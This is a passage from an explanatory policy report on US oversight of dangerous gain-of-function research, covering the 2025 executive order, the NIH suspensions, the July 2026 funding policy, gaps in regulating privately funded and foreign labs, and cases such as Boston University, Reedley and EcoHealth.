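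The order can apply to research on any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. Research falls under the order if it seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes and could have "significant societal consequences". The outcomes include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an agent that has died out.

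In section 7, Trump told agencies to put four terms into every life sciences contract and grant:

- The recipient agrees that complying with the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it does not operate, take part in or fund certain risky research that breaks the order's rules.
- If a researcher breaks the terms, the agency may treat this as a breach by the researcher's employer.
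- The agency may withdraw a violator's current federal funding at once and bar it from federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

A breach of the NIH Guidelines puts at risk only a university's NIH money for recombinant DNA research. Under the order's terms, one laboratory's breach could cost the university all its life sciences grants. But NIH did not withhold even the recombinant DNA money in the best-known breaches of the Guidelines, so an agency enforcing the order would probably begin with the researcher's own grants.

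NIH has also given itself an easier way to end a grant. Awards issued since 1 October 2025 include a term that lets NIH end them, as far as the law permits, if they no longer serve its priorities. Harvard Medical School lists the term in *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which it keeps for its researchers. If courts accept the term, NIH could stop an experiment without proving that anyone broke a safety rule.

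### What "material" adds

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or makes a false statement that is material to one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Recklessness counts as knowledge. A statement is material if it would tend to influence the decision to pay.

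A university accused of breaking a safety rule could once have argued that the rule was minor and that NIH would have paid anyway. It gives up much of that argument in advance if it accepts the order's first term.

Suppose a researcher privately expects an experiment to count as dangerous gain-of-function research, but the university certifies that the proposal contains none. NIH then pays $1 million a year for three years. If the university knew the certification was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, the government could sue for $9 million (three times the grant) plus penalties, provided the court treated the whole grant as the government's loss. A federal appeals court took that approach to the disputed payments in *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a case about an NIH training grant at Cornell's medical school.

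The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. A technician who knew of a breach like the one at San Francisco in 1977 could now sue and might receive several hundred thousand dollars. This could make violations much harder to hide, even if NIH never inspected a laboratory.

This threat has limits. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If the government knows of a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A researcher who sincerely misread a vague definition would have a good defence, because an honest mistake is not fraud. Private citizens cannot use the Act to sue a state, which protects many state universities from whistleblower suits, though not from the other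 penalties.

The order's first term therefore gives a funding condition some of the force of a statute, but only against those who ask for federal money. It does not reach Laboratory C, the company that takes no federal money, because Laboratory C submits no claims that could be false.

### How NIH carried out the suspension

In its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and warned that it intended to suspend existing projects. It asked researchers to look for such work in their own laboratories and to plan how to halt it safely.

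In its second *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, NIH announced that of the projects covered by the order, it would end support for the foreign ones and suspend the rest. It also told every institution with an NIH award to search its research by 30 June for projects that NIH had missed.

Universities had 12 days. The University of Michigan's *Terminating Gain of Function Research*, a notice to its staff, gave researchers until 25 June to complete a self-assessment or contact the biosafety committee's staff. The self-assessment form was named after the two categories in the 2024 policy, which the order had just replaced. A university that had prepared for the old policy had a form to use, although it would not have matched the new definition exactly.

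The 2025 suspension was stricter than the 2014 pause. Officials had called the pause voluntary for researchers with existing grants, but in 2025 NIH suspended the grants themselves. NIH had also exempted nearly half of the projects it stopped under the earlier pause. In 2025 it would not accept requests for exceptions, although the order allowed agency heads to make exceptions.

The suspension also applied to "unfunded collaborations", in which NIH contributed something other than money. For example, an NIH scientist might lend expertise to a project that a foundation paid for. NIH could withdraw the scientist, but the foundation could continue the project.

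### The dispute over which projects counted

NIH's leaders and the staff of its infectious disease institute, NIAID, disagreed about which projects to stop. According to NIH's public account, reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office asked NIAID to identify every project that might fall under the definition. NIAID's staff did so, but then cut the list to the projects they judged to qualify. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with a final decision on each project to follow.

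NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate. Pausing everything first keeps a funder from judging its own projects. But it also stops work that nobody has yet found to be dangerous, and a temporary pause can last a long time.

In July NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments, according to Reason (2025). Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40 awards and counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also reported on a letter, obtained by the journal *Science*, in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

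A year later, NIH had apparently not suspended most of those 172 awards. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 policy, still puts the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The tuberculosis projects became the main example of a definition that was too broad. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, and some of the halted studies concerned the basic biology of the bacterium. But the order does not require pandemic potential. One of its seven outcomes is resistance to useful treatment, and a study of how the bacterium survives antibiotics could easily come close to that. Whether such a study "could result in significant societal consequences" is a matter of judgement, of the kind the NIAID staff had tried to make.

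NIH also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网. Stopping that work is harder to defend, even if the order is read broadly.

The American Society for Microbiology organised a protest letter from 40 organisations to the NIH director, arguing that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostic tests and making the country more vulnerable to disease (ASM, 2025). Richard Ebright, who had criticised the 2017 review as too weak, called the order a "major step", but some opponents of the research were disappointed that Trump had not banned the funding immediately, as an earlier draft of the order had reportedly proposed.

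### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

OSTP's 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later, and the White House released it on 28 July. As in 2014, researchers bore the burden of the delay.

The 2026 policy replaces the 2024 rules and earlier ones, including the 2017 guidance under which HHS reviewed four projects. It divides research into two main categories. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, but only after an outside body has reviewed it to make sure it is not in the prohibited category.

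| | Dangerous | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of one of the seven outcomes | The research seeks or achieves it, or carries a "substantial risk" of achieving it | The research "could potentially" lead to it |
| Possible consequences | Significant harm to society | Significant harm to society |
| Federal funding | Prohibited | Allowed after review |

For the lower threshold, the U.S. Government says research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure for a "substantial risk", so the review body will have to decide where the prohibition begins.

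Both categories are wider than the order's definition. The order covered only research that sought or achieved a specified outcome, while the policy also prohibits research with a substantial risk of achieving one by accident. The policy covers agents that could harm any living thing, not just people, and agents that spoil food, water or equipment. It also prohibits creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear these microbes could threaten all life on Earth.

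In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Like the bans in NIH's 1976 rules, it works only through funding, but it covers every federal agency.

The ban may also be less absolute than it looks. In a footnote, the government accepts that some research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, and that agencies should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. An experiment with one of the seven outcomes could therefore be allowed if a reviewer thought its benefits large enough. This test resembles the 2017 review, but the new policy applies it earlier, when deciding whether the research counts as dangerous.

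Purely computational research is exempt, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where biology and AI meet.

### Attestation, review and audit

The lead researcher must first attest in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. The institution's designated official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate. If the research may meet either definition, the researcher and a new institutional committee analyse its risks and benefits before applying.

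The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The government encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require any outside members, whereas NIH requires them on biosafety committees.

If an agency wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, the institution must complete a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that none becomes dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make its recommendation. In a public health emergency or a matter of national security, agency heads can ask for a recommendation within 30 days.

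The policy calls this body an independent third party, but federal agencies set it up, government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts, and it advises the agency that wants to fund the research. That makes it less independent than an outside regulator. It is also easier to abolish than a board created by Congress, because a later president could end it by order, just as Trump's order ended the 2024 policy the day before it took effect. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would have Congress create a board to review federal funding for high-risk life sciences research.

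Still, the new system corrects a weakness in the 2017 review, which depended on funding agencies to refer projects. The review body can now check decisions not to refer by auditing a random sample of up to 25% of "negative attestations" each year. These are statements in which researchers declare that their proposals meet neither definition.

Audits could greatly increase scrutiny. If researchers made negative attestations for 1,000 successful proposals, the body could audit up to 250 of them, the 25% maximum. But there is no minimum, so it could also audit very few. An audit of paperwork might also miss a researcher who wrote an accurate proposal and later did something else.

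The government requires researchers to monitor their own projects for later changes. If federally funded work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and inform the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a change, even an unexpected one, can lose current funding and be ineligible for five years.

That penalty gives researchers a strong reason to watch their results closely, but it may also encourage them to avoid any experiment whose outcome is hard to predict, including many harmless ones.

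### Research that others pay for

An institution that takes federal life sciences money must evaluate all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous research funded from other sources to the agency that gives it the most life sciences money. Agencies pass the information to the White House and treat it as confidential business information where appropriate.

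The policy's institution-wide condition requires reporting but does not require institutions to stop research. For privately funded projects, the government only "strongly" encourages institutions to adopt procedures to prevent and stop dangerous gain-of-function research. The NIH Guidelines go much further for the work they cover, because their safety rules also bind company-funded projects.

The order might have led to a stricter rule, depending on how its section 7(b) certification is read. The certification concerned "any dangerous gain-of-function research or other life-science research in foreign countries" that breaks the rules. If "in foreign countries" limits only the "other life-science research", a university that hosted a company's dangerous experiment in the United States might be unable to sign, and would have to end the experiment or lose its grants. If the phrase limits both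 kinds of research, the certification covers only work abroad.

The policy omits this certification from its award terms but keeps versions of the other three, and the government gives no reason for the omission. OSTP cannot repeal a president's order, so agencies may still add the certification when they write their guidance. Agencies could also decide what institutions must do about privately funded work, because the policy requires each institution to have procedures for "identifying and addressing" dangerous research in all its laboratories. An agency could interpret "addressing" such research to mean stopping it.

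The order also called for a public source of information on the research that institutions reported, including suspended projects where the law allowed. The policy provides for less public disclosure, since the review body will publish its recommendations each year but the reports on privately funded research go to the government.

### What each of the five laboratories must do

The table compares the two federal pauses with the 2026 policy for an experiment that counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

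| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**, federal grant | No new federal money; existing work could continue until the instalment ran out | NIH suspends the funding | No federal money |
| **B**, company-paid, same university | May continue | May continue, without any NIH support | May continue, but the university must report it each year |
| **C**, company without federal money | May continue; the government asks for a pause | May continue | May continue; the government urges equivalent oversight |
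| **D**, foreign, US subaward | No new federal money | NIH ends or suspends the funding, depending on the country | No federal money |
| **E**, foreign, no US money | May continue; the government asks for a pause | May continue | May continue; the government urges a worldwide halt |

Laboratory A could still apply for federal money if it changed the experiment enough for the review body to judge it no longer dangerous. Laboratory D could do the same in many countries, but would also have to meet American safety standards.

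The government will now learn about Laboratory B's experiment. In 2016 NSABB wanted oversight "regardless of funding source", and this reporting is a modest step towards it. A university may also not want to report a privately funded experiment that its main funder considers too dangerous to support. Some administrators will probably refuse to host such work even though they could lawfully host it.

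The government also warns institutions without federal funding, such as Laboratory C, that conducting such research without adopting equivalent oversight "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". That could matter to a company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but it means little to one that never expects to need a federal grant or contract. The government admits that stopping all such research would require a statute.

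### The objections and the government's replies

Scientists who want stricter rules and scientists who want looser rules both complain that the policy is vague. Marc Lipsitch, who wants stricter rules, told *Science* that the ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the summary in Reardon (2026), *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to "put a chill on" infectious disease research in general.

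The vagueness is partly deliberate. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a shift from regulating a limited list of pathogens to regulating research by its possible consequences. A rule based on consequences can cover a dangerous pathogen that nobody thought to list, but it is harder than with a list for researchers to know in advance whether the rule covers their work, because two reasonable experts may disagree about the same experiment.

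The definition of harm adds to the uncertainty. The government's examples of significant consequences include both a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses for an important farm product. A study of a crop disease might therefore qualify even if the disease cannot infect people. Even the much narrower 2014 definition led some researchers to stop work it may not have covered.

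The U.S. Government replies that it does not intend to prevent researchers from conducting or publishing basic research and that the policy will streamline oversight. The streamlining claim has some basis, since one policy and one review body replace several overlapping sets of rules. But the government's stated intent is less reassuring to a researcher who could lose five years of funding for a wrong guess. Bhattacharya also wants scientists to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment, whether or not it counts as high-risk, so the policy is evidently meant to encourage some extra caution.

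Another complaint concerns the burden on institutions. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, from the law firm Butler Snow, advises them to prepare for new review structures, annual training for researchers, changes to how they handle proposals, and monitoring of some privately funded work. The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need the new committee and responsible official. One passage requires them only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous federal research, while another requires them at every institution with any federal life sciences funding. Under the second version, a small college with one grant to study wildflowers would need a committee to review dangerous pathogen research.

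The objection about vaccines and treatments is the most serious, because a mistake there could lead to deaths in the next epidemic. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against bioterrorism.

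Unlike the 2017 review, the 2026 policy has no exclusion for pathogens that result from vaccine production, and two of its seven outcomes concern resistance to vaccines and treatments. Researchers who want to test whether a vaccine still works against a changed virus may have to show that their experiment could not cause significant harm, or that its benefits are large enough.

The MERS mouse projects that NIH exempted from the 2014 pause would probably need outside review now, because adapting a virus to a new animal changes its host range, which is on the list of outcomes. With a good case, they might pass within 90 days. During the 2025 suspension, they could not have applied for an exception.

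### Is the suspension still in force?

The 2025 suspension ends once agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. The policy's introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, which end on 16 January 2027, but its implementation section gives them 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026. NIH told universities in July that it would work to the 120-day deadline. The review body was due by 18 October.

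The guidance had still not been issued by mid-November. Harvard Medical School, in a list that includes notices up to 16 November, placed the policy under future changes and told researchers that flagged projects remained paused. On 13 November, NIH issued instructions for a related part of the 2025 order, on companies that make custom DNA. From July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, which aims to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them.

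If agencies use the full 180 days, the tuberculosis researchers could wait about 19 months from the June 2025 notice before NIH can start processing their projects. The wait could be longer, since OSTP has already missed one deadline. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so researchers cannot use it to make agencies move faster.

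## Which privately funded research in the United States stays outside the rules?

An American company may lawfully make a pathogen more dangerous with its own money, provided that its purpose is peaceful, the pathogen is not on the government's select agent list and no state or local rule forbids the work. If the company takes no federal life sciences funding, it generally does not have to tell the government. Nobody knows how many companies do this, and the number may be very small. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy and a draft law to deal with such research, but they have apparently published neither.

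### The missing strategy

Section 5 of Executive Order 14292 concerns research without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered. Trump gave the White House science office, OSTP, a deadline to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money across the country. If existing law gave agencies too little power, OSTP was to send him a legislative proposal by the same deadline. The law firm Lathrop GPM put the deadline at 1 November 2025 and advised anyone doing privately funded work to watch for the strategy. The Heritage Foundation opinion article *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* later complained that the date had passed.

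The government admits in footnote 1 of its July 2026 policy that stopping all such research by American entities would take a statute. It adds that an interagency working group "will" explore regulatory, legislative or other measures, including some for privately funded research. Officials may have sent Trump an unpublished proposal, since the order did not tell them to make it public. But the footnote suggests that they were still deciding what to propose more than eight months after the deadline. For now, the government only encourages institutions without federal money to follow the policy.

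The best-known bills in Congress would not cover privately funded research either. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists three, S. 738, S. 854 and H.R. 1864, as ways to review or ban federally funded work. S. 854, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review only federal funding. Representative Morgan Griffith sponsors a companion bill in the House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. The act would make the funding condition more durable but would not extend it to researchers it doesn't already cover.

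A Senate bill of February 2025 would go somewhat further. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the bill as a ban on federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research, for example on flu viruses and coronaviruses. On that description, a university could lose its grants for hosting Laboratory B's experiment, even though a company, not the government, paid for it. Laboratory C, the company with no grants, could carry on.

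### How much of this research is there?

GAO had asked about privately funded research a few years earlier, while examining the 2017 rules for reviewing experiments on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. GAO's *High-Risk Research* (2023) reports that OSTP and National Security Council officials could not say how much of this research is privately funded. OSTP said the 2017 rules dealt with federal funding because officials understood at the time that it supported the majority of the work. That may well have been true, but a majority could still leave out a good deal of research, and nobody appears to have measured how much.

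Gerald Epstein, who helped write the 2017 guidance at the White House, has since argued that the risks "do not disappear merely because no government funds are involved". According to Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024), he was not sure whether companies do this kind of work.

Companies probably do little of this research, because high-containment laboratories are expensive and a company needs a product to sell. GAO found in 2026 that experts and published studies broadly agreed that the research carries risks, but not on how far it has directly led to vaccines or treatments.

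A company might fund such research to develop a vaccine. In 2018, Canadian academics with drug industry money announced that they had made horsepox for this purpose. Horsepox is closely related to smallpox and no longer exists in nature. The announcement raised the question of whether they had made it easier for someone else to recreate smallpox. In a 2023 article summarised in the National Defense University's *Private sector research could pose a pandemic risk*, Epstein used the case to show that the money and skill to make such viruses exist outside government. Recreating an extinct agent is now one of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy, but an American company could still pay for a similar project itself.

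To get better information, GAO recommended in 2009 that a single body regularly evaluate all the country's high-containment laboratories. The White House disagreed. In September 2022 National Security Council staff told GAO that they had no position on the idea, and as of December 2025 the government had not adopted it.

The annual reports that the July 2026 policy requires will leave out companies such as Laboratory C, about which the government knows least.

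### Boston University, 2022: whose money was it?

It can be hard to tell whether an experiment is privately funded. On 14 October 2022, Mohsan Saeed, a virologist at Boston University, and his colleagues posted a paper online about why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus seemed to make people less ill than the original. They had made a hybrid of the two and tested it on mice that are very sensitive to the disease. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while the original virus had killed all such mice in earlier research, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022) in The New York Times. The Daily Mail reported that scientists had created a deadly new strain.

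Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, told the news site STAT that Boston University should have discussed the experiments with NIH beforehand. The 2017 review applied only to research that HHS was considering paying for, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and was therefore exempt. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that Ronald Corley, the head of the laboratory, conceded to STAT that the rules were not completely clear, calling it "a murky world". NIH told GBH News that its infectious disease institute had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments (*Boston University defends COVID-19 research, calling criticism inaccurate*, 2022).

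Saeed's team had nevertheless acknowledged five NIH grants in the paper. On 20 October Lauer (2022), NIH's deputy director for outside research, wrote to ask the university why. He quoted NIH's guidance that researchers should acknowledge a grant only if the work arises directly from it and falls within its scope. Waters (2022), the university's vice president for research, replied five days later with an account of each grant:

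- One was for studying a different part of the virus. It had helped to pay for a system for producing variants, which Saeed used again for the Omicron paper.
- One belonged to a Cleveland Clinic research centre in Florida, which had developed a technique that Saeed used. Boston University received none of that money.
- One supported the university's institute for clinical research, which had helped Saeed and others to make shared materials, including cells that he used.
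- Two had bought laboratory instruments that the team used.

Waters concluded that the researchers should have acknowledged only the two instrument grants. By her account, NIH had paid for many of the tools but not for the experiment. That is a reasonable reading of NIH's own definition of a grant's scope, although the university had an obvious interest in reading it that way. Her answer did not settle whether HHS should have reviewed the work, because Lauer had asked only about acknowledgements.

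A laboratory can therefore develop its methods with a federal grant and then use other money for the experiment that would otherwise need a review. There is little sign that Saeed did this to avoid a review. The paper lists university startup funds, which universities commonly give to new professors, and Waters described him as beginning his career there.

The NIH Guidelines still applied because the university had NIH support for recombinant research. Its biosafety committee had approved the work, but no federal body considered whether the experiment was worth the risk.

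Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Syra Madad, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the study appeared to meet the criteria for review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, did not consider it particularly risky, because the coronavirus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the two strains in the hybrid. Some scientists thought reviewers would have approved it.

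Federal money did not guarantee a review either. A month earlier, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published a study in which they gave mice a similar hybrid. The FDA said the rules did not apply because the researchers had set out to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the 2011 bird flu experiments, replied that any research needs a review if it could be expected to enhance such a pathogen. He also complained that nobody is responsible for scanning published papers, so particular experiments come to public attention through "random events".

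If Boston University paid for a similar study today, it might have to report it, but it would still not need federal approval.

### What the select agent rules miss

The select agent rules are the main federal rules that bind companies without grants. The Congressional Research Service calls them a "partial exception" to the lack of a general federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties.

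The law requires the health secretary to list agents that could pose a severe threat to public health. A newly created pathogen may not be on the list, and officials may not know it exists. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about planned research that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. Seven months later, the CDC listed hybrids made by adding material from the original SARS virus to the COVID-19 virus, warning that an escape could cause another public health emergency. Otherwise, the CDC might not have learned of the research until it was published.

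The new entry in the select agent rules was also narrow. GAO concluded that the rules did not cover Boston University's hybrid because it combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

The CDC could have covered such work by listing the COVID-19 virus itself, but its officials told GAO that this would have hampered the pandemic response. Clinics would have had to report every positive sample, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have done much of the research on treatments. The CDC may exempt people from the rules during an emergency, but for no more than 60 days, and the pandemic had already lasted more than two years. GAO wanted the agency to assess this limit and ask Congress for more flexibility if necessary.

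A list works reasonably well for anthrax, which relatively few laboratories need to handle and officials have long known about. It works badly for a new, fast-spreading virus when thousands of clinics need to handle samples and many researchers want to experiment on it.

The July 2026 policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, so a company without federal money still has to comply only with a list.

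### Reedley, 2022–2023: a laboratory nobody knew about

Officials cannot enforce a rule, even one that binds everyone, at a laboratory they do not know exists. HHS has no power to license or regulate a new private laboratory unless the laboratory plans to store or use select agents. GAO warned in 2023 that dangerous work could therefore be going on in unknown places.

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the back wall of a building. In 2023 city officials obtained a warrant and found blood and tissue samples, biological agents and 1,000 mice inside, according to *US representatives unveil illegal Reedley lab investigation report*, from the Office of Rep. Jim Costa. In October federal agents arrested the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, who had used the name David He.

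The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused the CDC of neglecting the case. According to the committee, city officials found a refrigerator with containers labelled "Ebola" that the CDC had missed, and the CDC still saw no need to test the contents before they were destroyed. The CDC strongly disputed the report, telling Newsweek that it had responded to local requests for help and had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. A committee spokesperson replied that the CDC had helped only after the city approached its congressman.

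Han reported in the South China Morning Post that the committee could not say how dangerous the laboratory had been because nobody tested the samples. A label does not prove that a container held Ebola. The accounts of the search also did not describe any attempt to make a pathogen more dangerous, so Reedley is poor evidence that companies are secretly doing gain-of-function research, but much better evidence that the government would not notice if they were. Ebola is a select agent, so if the containers did hold it, the rules applied to Zhu all along, but nobody was in a position to enforce them.

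Zhu's prosecution has also been slow. ABC30 Fresno's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) describes him as convicted of operating the facility, but in August 2026 the court postponed his sentencing so he could ask for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another delay in October.

The federal government has mostly treated the Reedley laboratory as a China problem. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a legal update from August 2026, cites the case among the reasons for restrictions on investment, exports and government purchasing that involve Chinese companies. These restrictions would do little about a similar laboratory whose owner had no foreign ties.

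### State and local rules

The Boston experiments did get one outside check that did not depend on federal money, which was approval from the city's Public Health Commission (Branswell, 2022, *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*).

The approval may not have been specific to the hybrid. CBS News reported that the commission had approved a research protocol from March 2020, more than a year before anyone had identified Omicron. The protocol cannot have mentioned the hybrid unless the researchers later amended it.

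A state could go further and ban a type of experiment. States can regulate hazards within their borders without offering money in return, so a ban would stop Laboratory C as well as the two university laboratories. The company could avoid the ban by moving to another state, as companies could have avoided the state and town rules on recombinant DNA in the 1980s. A ban might still discourage a company with an expensive high-containment laboratory in the state, since such a building is hard to replace.

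### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen

The government can also put pressure on companies without grants through their suppliers. Many laboratories order custom DNA instead of making it, and suppliers that screen orders check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that set requirements for federally funded researchers who buy synthetic DNA. In section 4(b) of the 2025 order, Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it, so the new version was due in early August 2025. He also told every agency that funds life sciences research to ensure that the researchers it funds buy from suppliers that follow the revised framework. The order's enforcement terms apply to this requirement too, so a university that ignores it could lose its federal funding.

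The requirement was not yet in force in late 2026. Researchers do not have to comply until July 2027, nearly two years after the revised framework was due.

This condition binds the customers, but it could also lead suppliers to screen orders from everyone else. Suppose a supplier gets 40% of its orders from researchers with federal grants. It would have to adopt screening to keep them, and it would probably find it simpler to screen all its orders than to run two systems. If Laboratory C bought from this supplier, it would have its orders screened too, even though it had never accepted a federal condition.

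Laboratory C could look for a supplier that does not screen, perhaps abroad, or buy a machine and make the DNA itself. The order partly addresses this by covering manufacturers as well as suppliers, but only when the buyer has federal funding. In section 5, Trump separately asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening in settings without federal funding, which suggests the White House did not expect the purchasing condition to be enough. That request was part of the strategy that officials have apparently not published.

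Screening also does little about an experiment that starts with a natural pathogen the laboratory already has. Suppliers can verify that a customer is genuine but can't tell if its experiment is wise, so an established drug company with a plausible vaccine project would probably get its order.

### What a law might require

After the Boston dispute, Zimmer and Mueller described one possible rule, similar to the select agent programme, that would require anyone doing this kind of research to register with the government. Karmella Haynes, a member of the biosecurity advisory board, thought a policy covering everyone would be ideal but enforcing it was not the board's job. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist, said that recommendations without the force of law would "not add up to anything". The Congressional Research Service has listed another option for Congress, allowing the research only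 in laboratories that meet set standards for design and operation.

Either law could cover Laboratory C. The objections resemble those of 1977. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, wanted clear instructions about paperwork so that scientists could get on with responding to new diseases. Gigi Gronvall worried about hampering research on viruses that had killed millions of people. A statute would also be harder to correct than a funding condition if Congress defined the research too broadly, as the 2014 pause did by including the MERS mouse projects.

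Registration would probably work best on established companies, which have the most to lose from breaking the law and are the least likely to be hiding. Someone like Zhu, who gave a false name, might never register. But a registration law could make an unregistered laboratory illegal regardless of what it stored, and Congress could use the law to let federal inspectors enter and take samples, a power the CDC said it lacked in Reedley.

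## How far do American funding conditions reach laboratories abroad?

American funding conditions reach a foreign laboratory only while it takes American money, and they mostly depend on the American institution that passes the money on. Laboratory D must follow the funder's rules because it has a subaward from an American grant, while Laboratory E takes no American money and need not follow them. When NIH tried to enforce its conditions on a laboratory in China, it could stop the payments but could not get the laboratory's records. Congress and the White House have since forbidden agencies to fund some foreign work, so the affected laboratories, like Laboratory E, need not follow the funder's rules.

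### How conditions pass down a subaward

Suppose a university in Ohio holds an NIH grant and gives part of it to a laboratory in Thailand. NIH deals with the university, which has to supervise the laboratory. Under the government's common rules for grants, the university must judge how likely the laboratory is to break the conditions, write those conditions into the subaward, read the laboratory's reports and follow up on any problems. It may also inspect the site or stop paying the laboratory. The rules also give NIH, its auditors and the university the right to see any records related to the grant.

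Federal money can pass through two organisations before it reaches a laboratory abroad. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) traced money from the U.S. Agency for International Development to the University of California, Davis, which passed some to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. EcoHealth Alliance then passed some to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. GAO warned that it might have missed some of the funding because federal reporting requirements were limited.

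The right to see records is hard to use abroad. American officials cannot enter a laboratory in another country without permission, and an American university might have to sue in a foreign court to enforce a subaward. NIH has also been slow to collect required information. The Washington Times (2023) quotes a finding that NIH did not receive 81 of 109 required annual audit reports from foreign grant recipients.

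### The Wuhan Institute of Virology

EcoHealth Alliance studied diseases that pass from animals to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to assess the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to humans. Over five years, EcoHealth passed $598,611 of NIH money to the Wuhan institute. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), gives the fullest account of how the conditions worked.

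In May 2016 staff at NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, asked whether the research fell under the 2014 funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the altered viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. NIAID decided that the pause did not apply, but required EcoHealth to stop the experiments and report the results if an altered virus grew much better than expected. The 2018 award set the limit at ten times the growth of the natural strain and required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a virus exceeded it.

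EcoHealth's report on the following year's work was due in September 2019. NIH's rules required staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but NIH did not ask for this one until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted it that August, and NIH then concluded that a virus in Wuhan had exceeded the limit.

EcoHealth disputes this. It told the auditors that NIH's website had locked it out, that it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report, and that the researchers had measured the virus's genetic material, which is a poor guide to how much live virus is present. The auditors did not judge the science. They agreed with NIH that a routine progress report is not immediate notice, but found that NIH had never defined "immediate". NIH does not believe that the experiments had any connection with COVID-19.

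The report was late because EcoHealth did not submit it and nobody at NIH asked for it, so a condition that was supposed to stop an experiment at once had no effect for about two years. These failures had little to do with China, since EcoHealth's staff met the institute's scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year.

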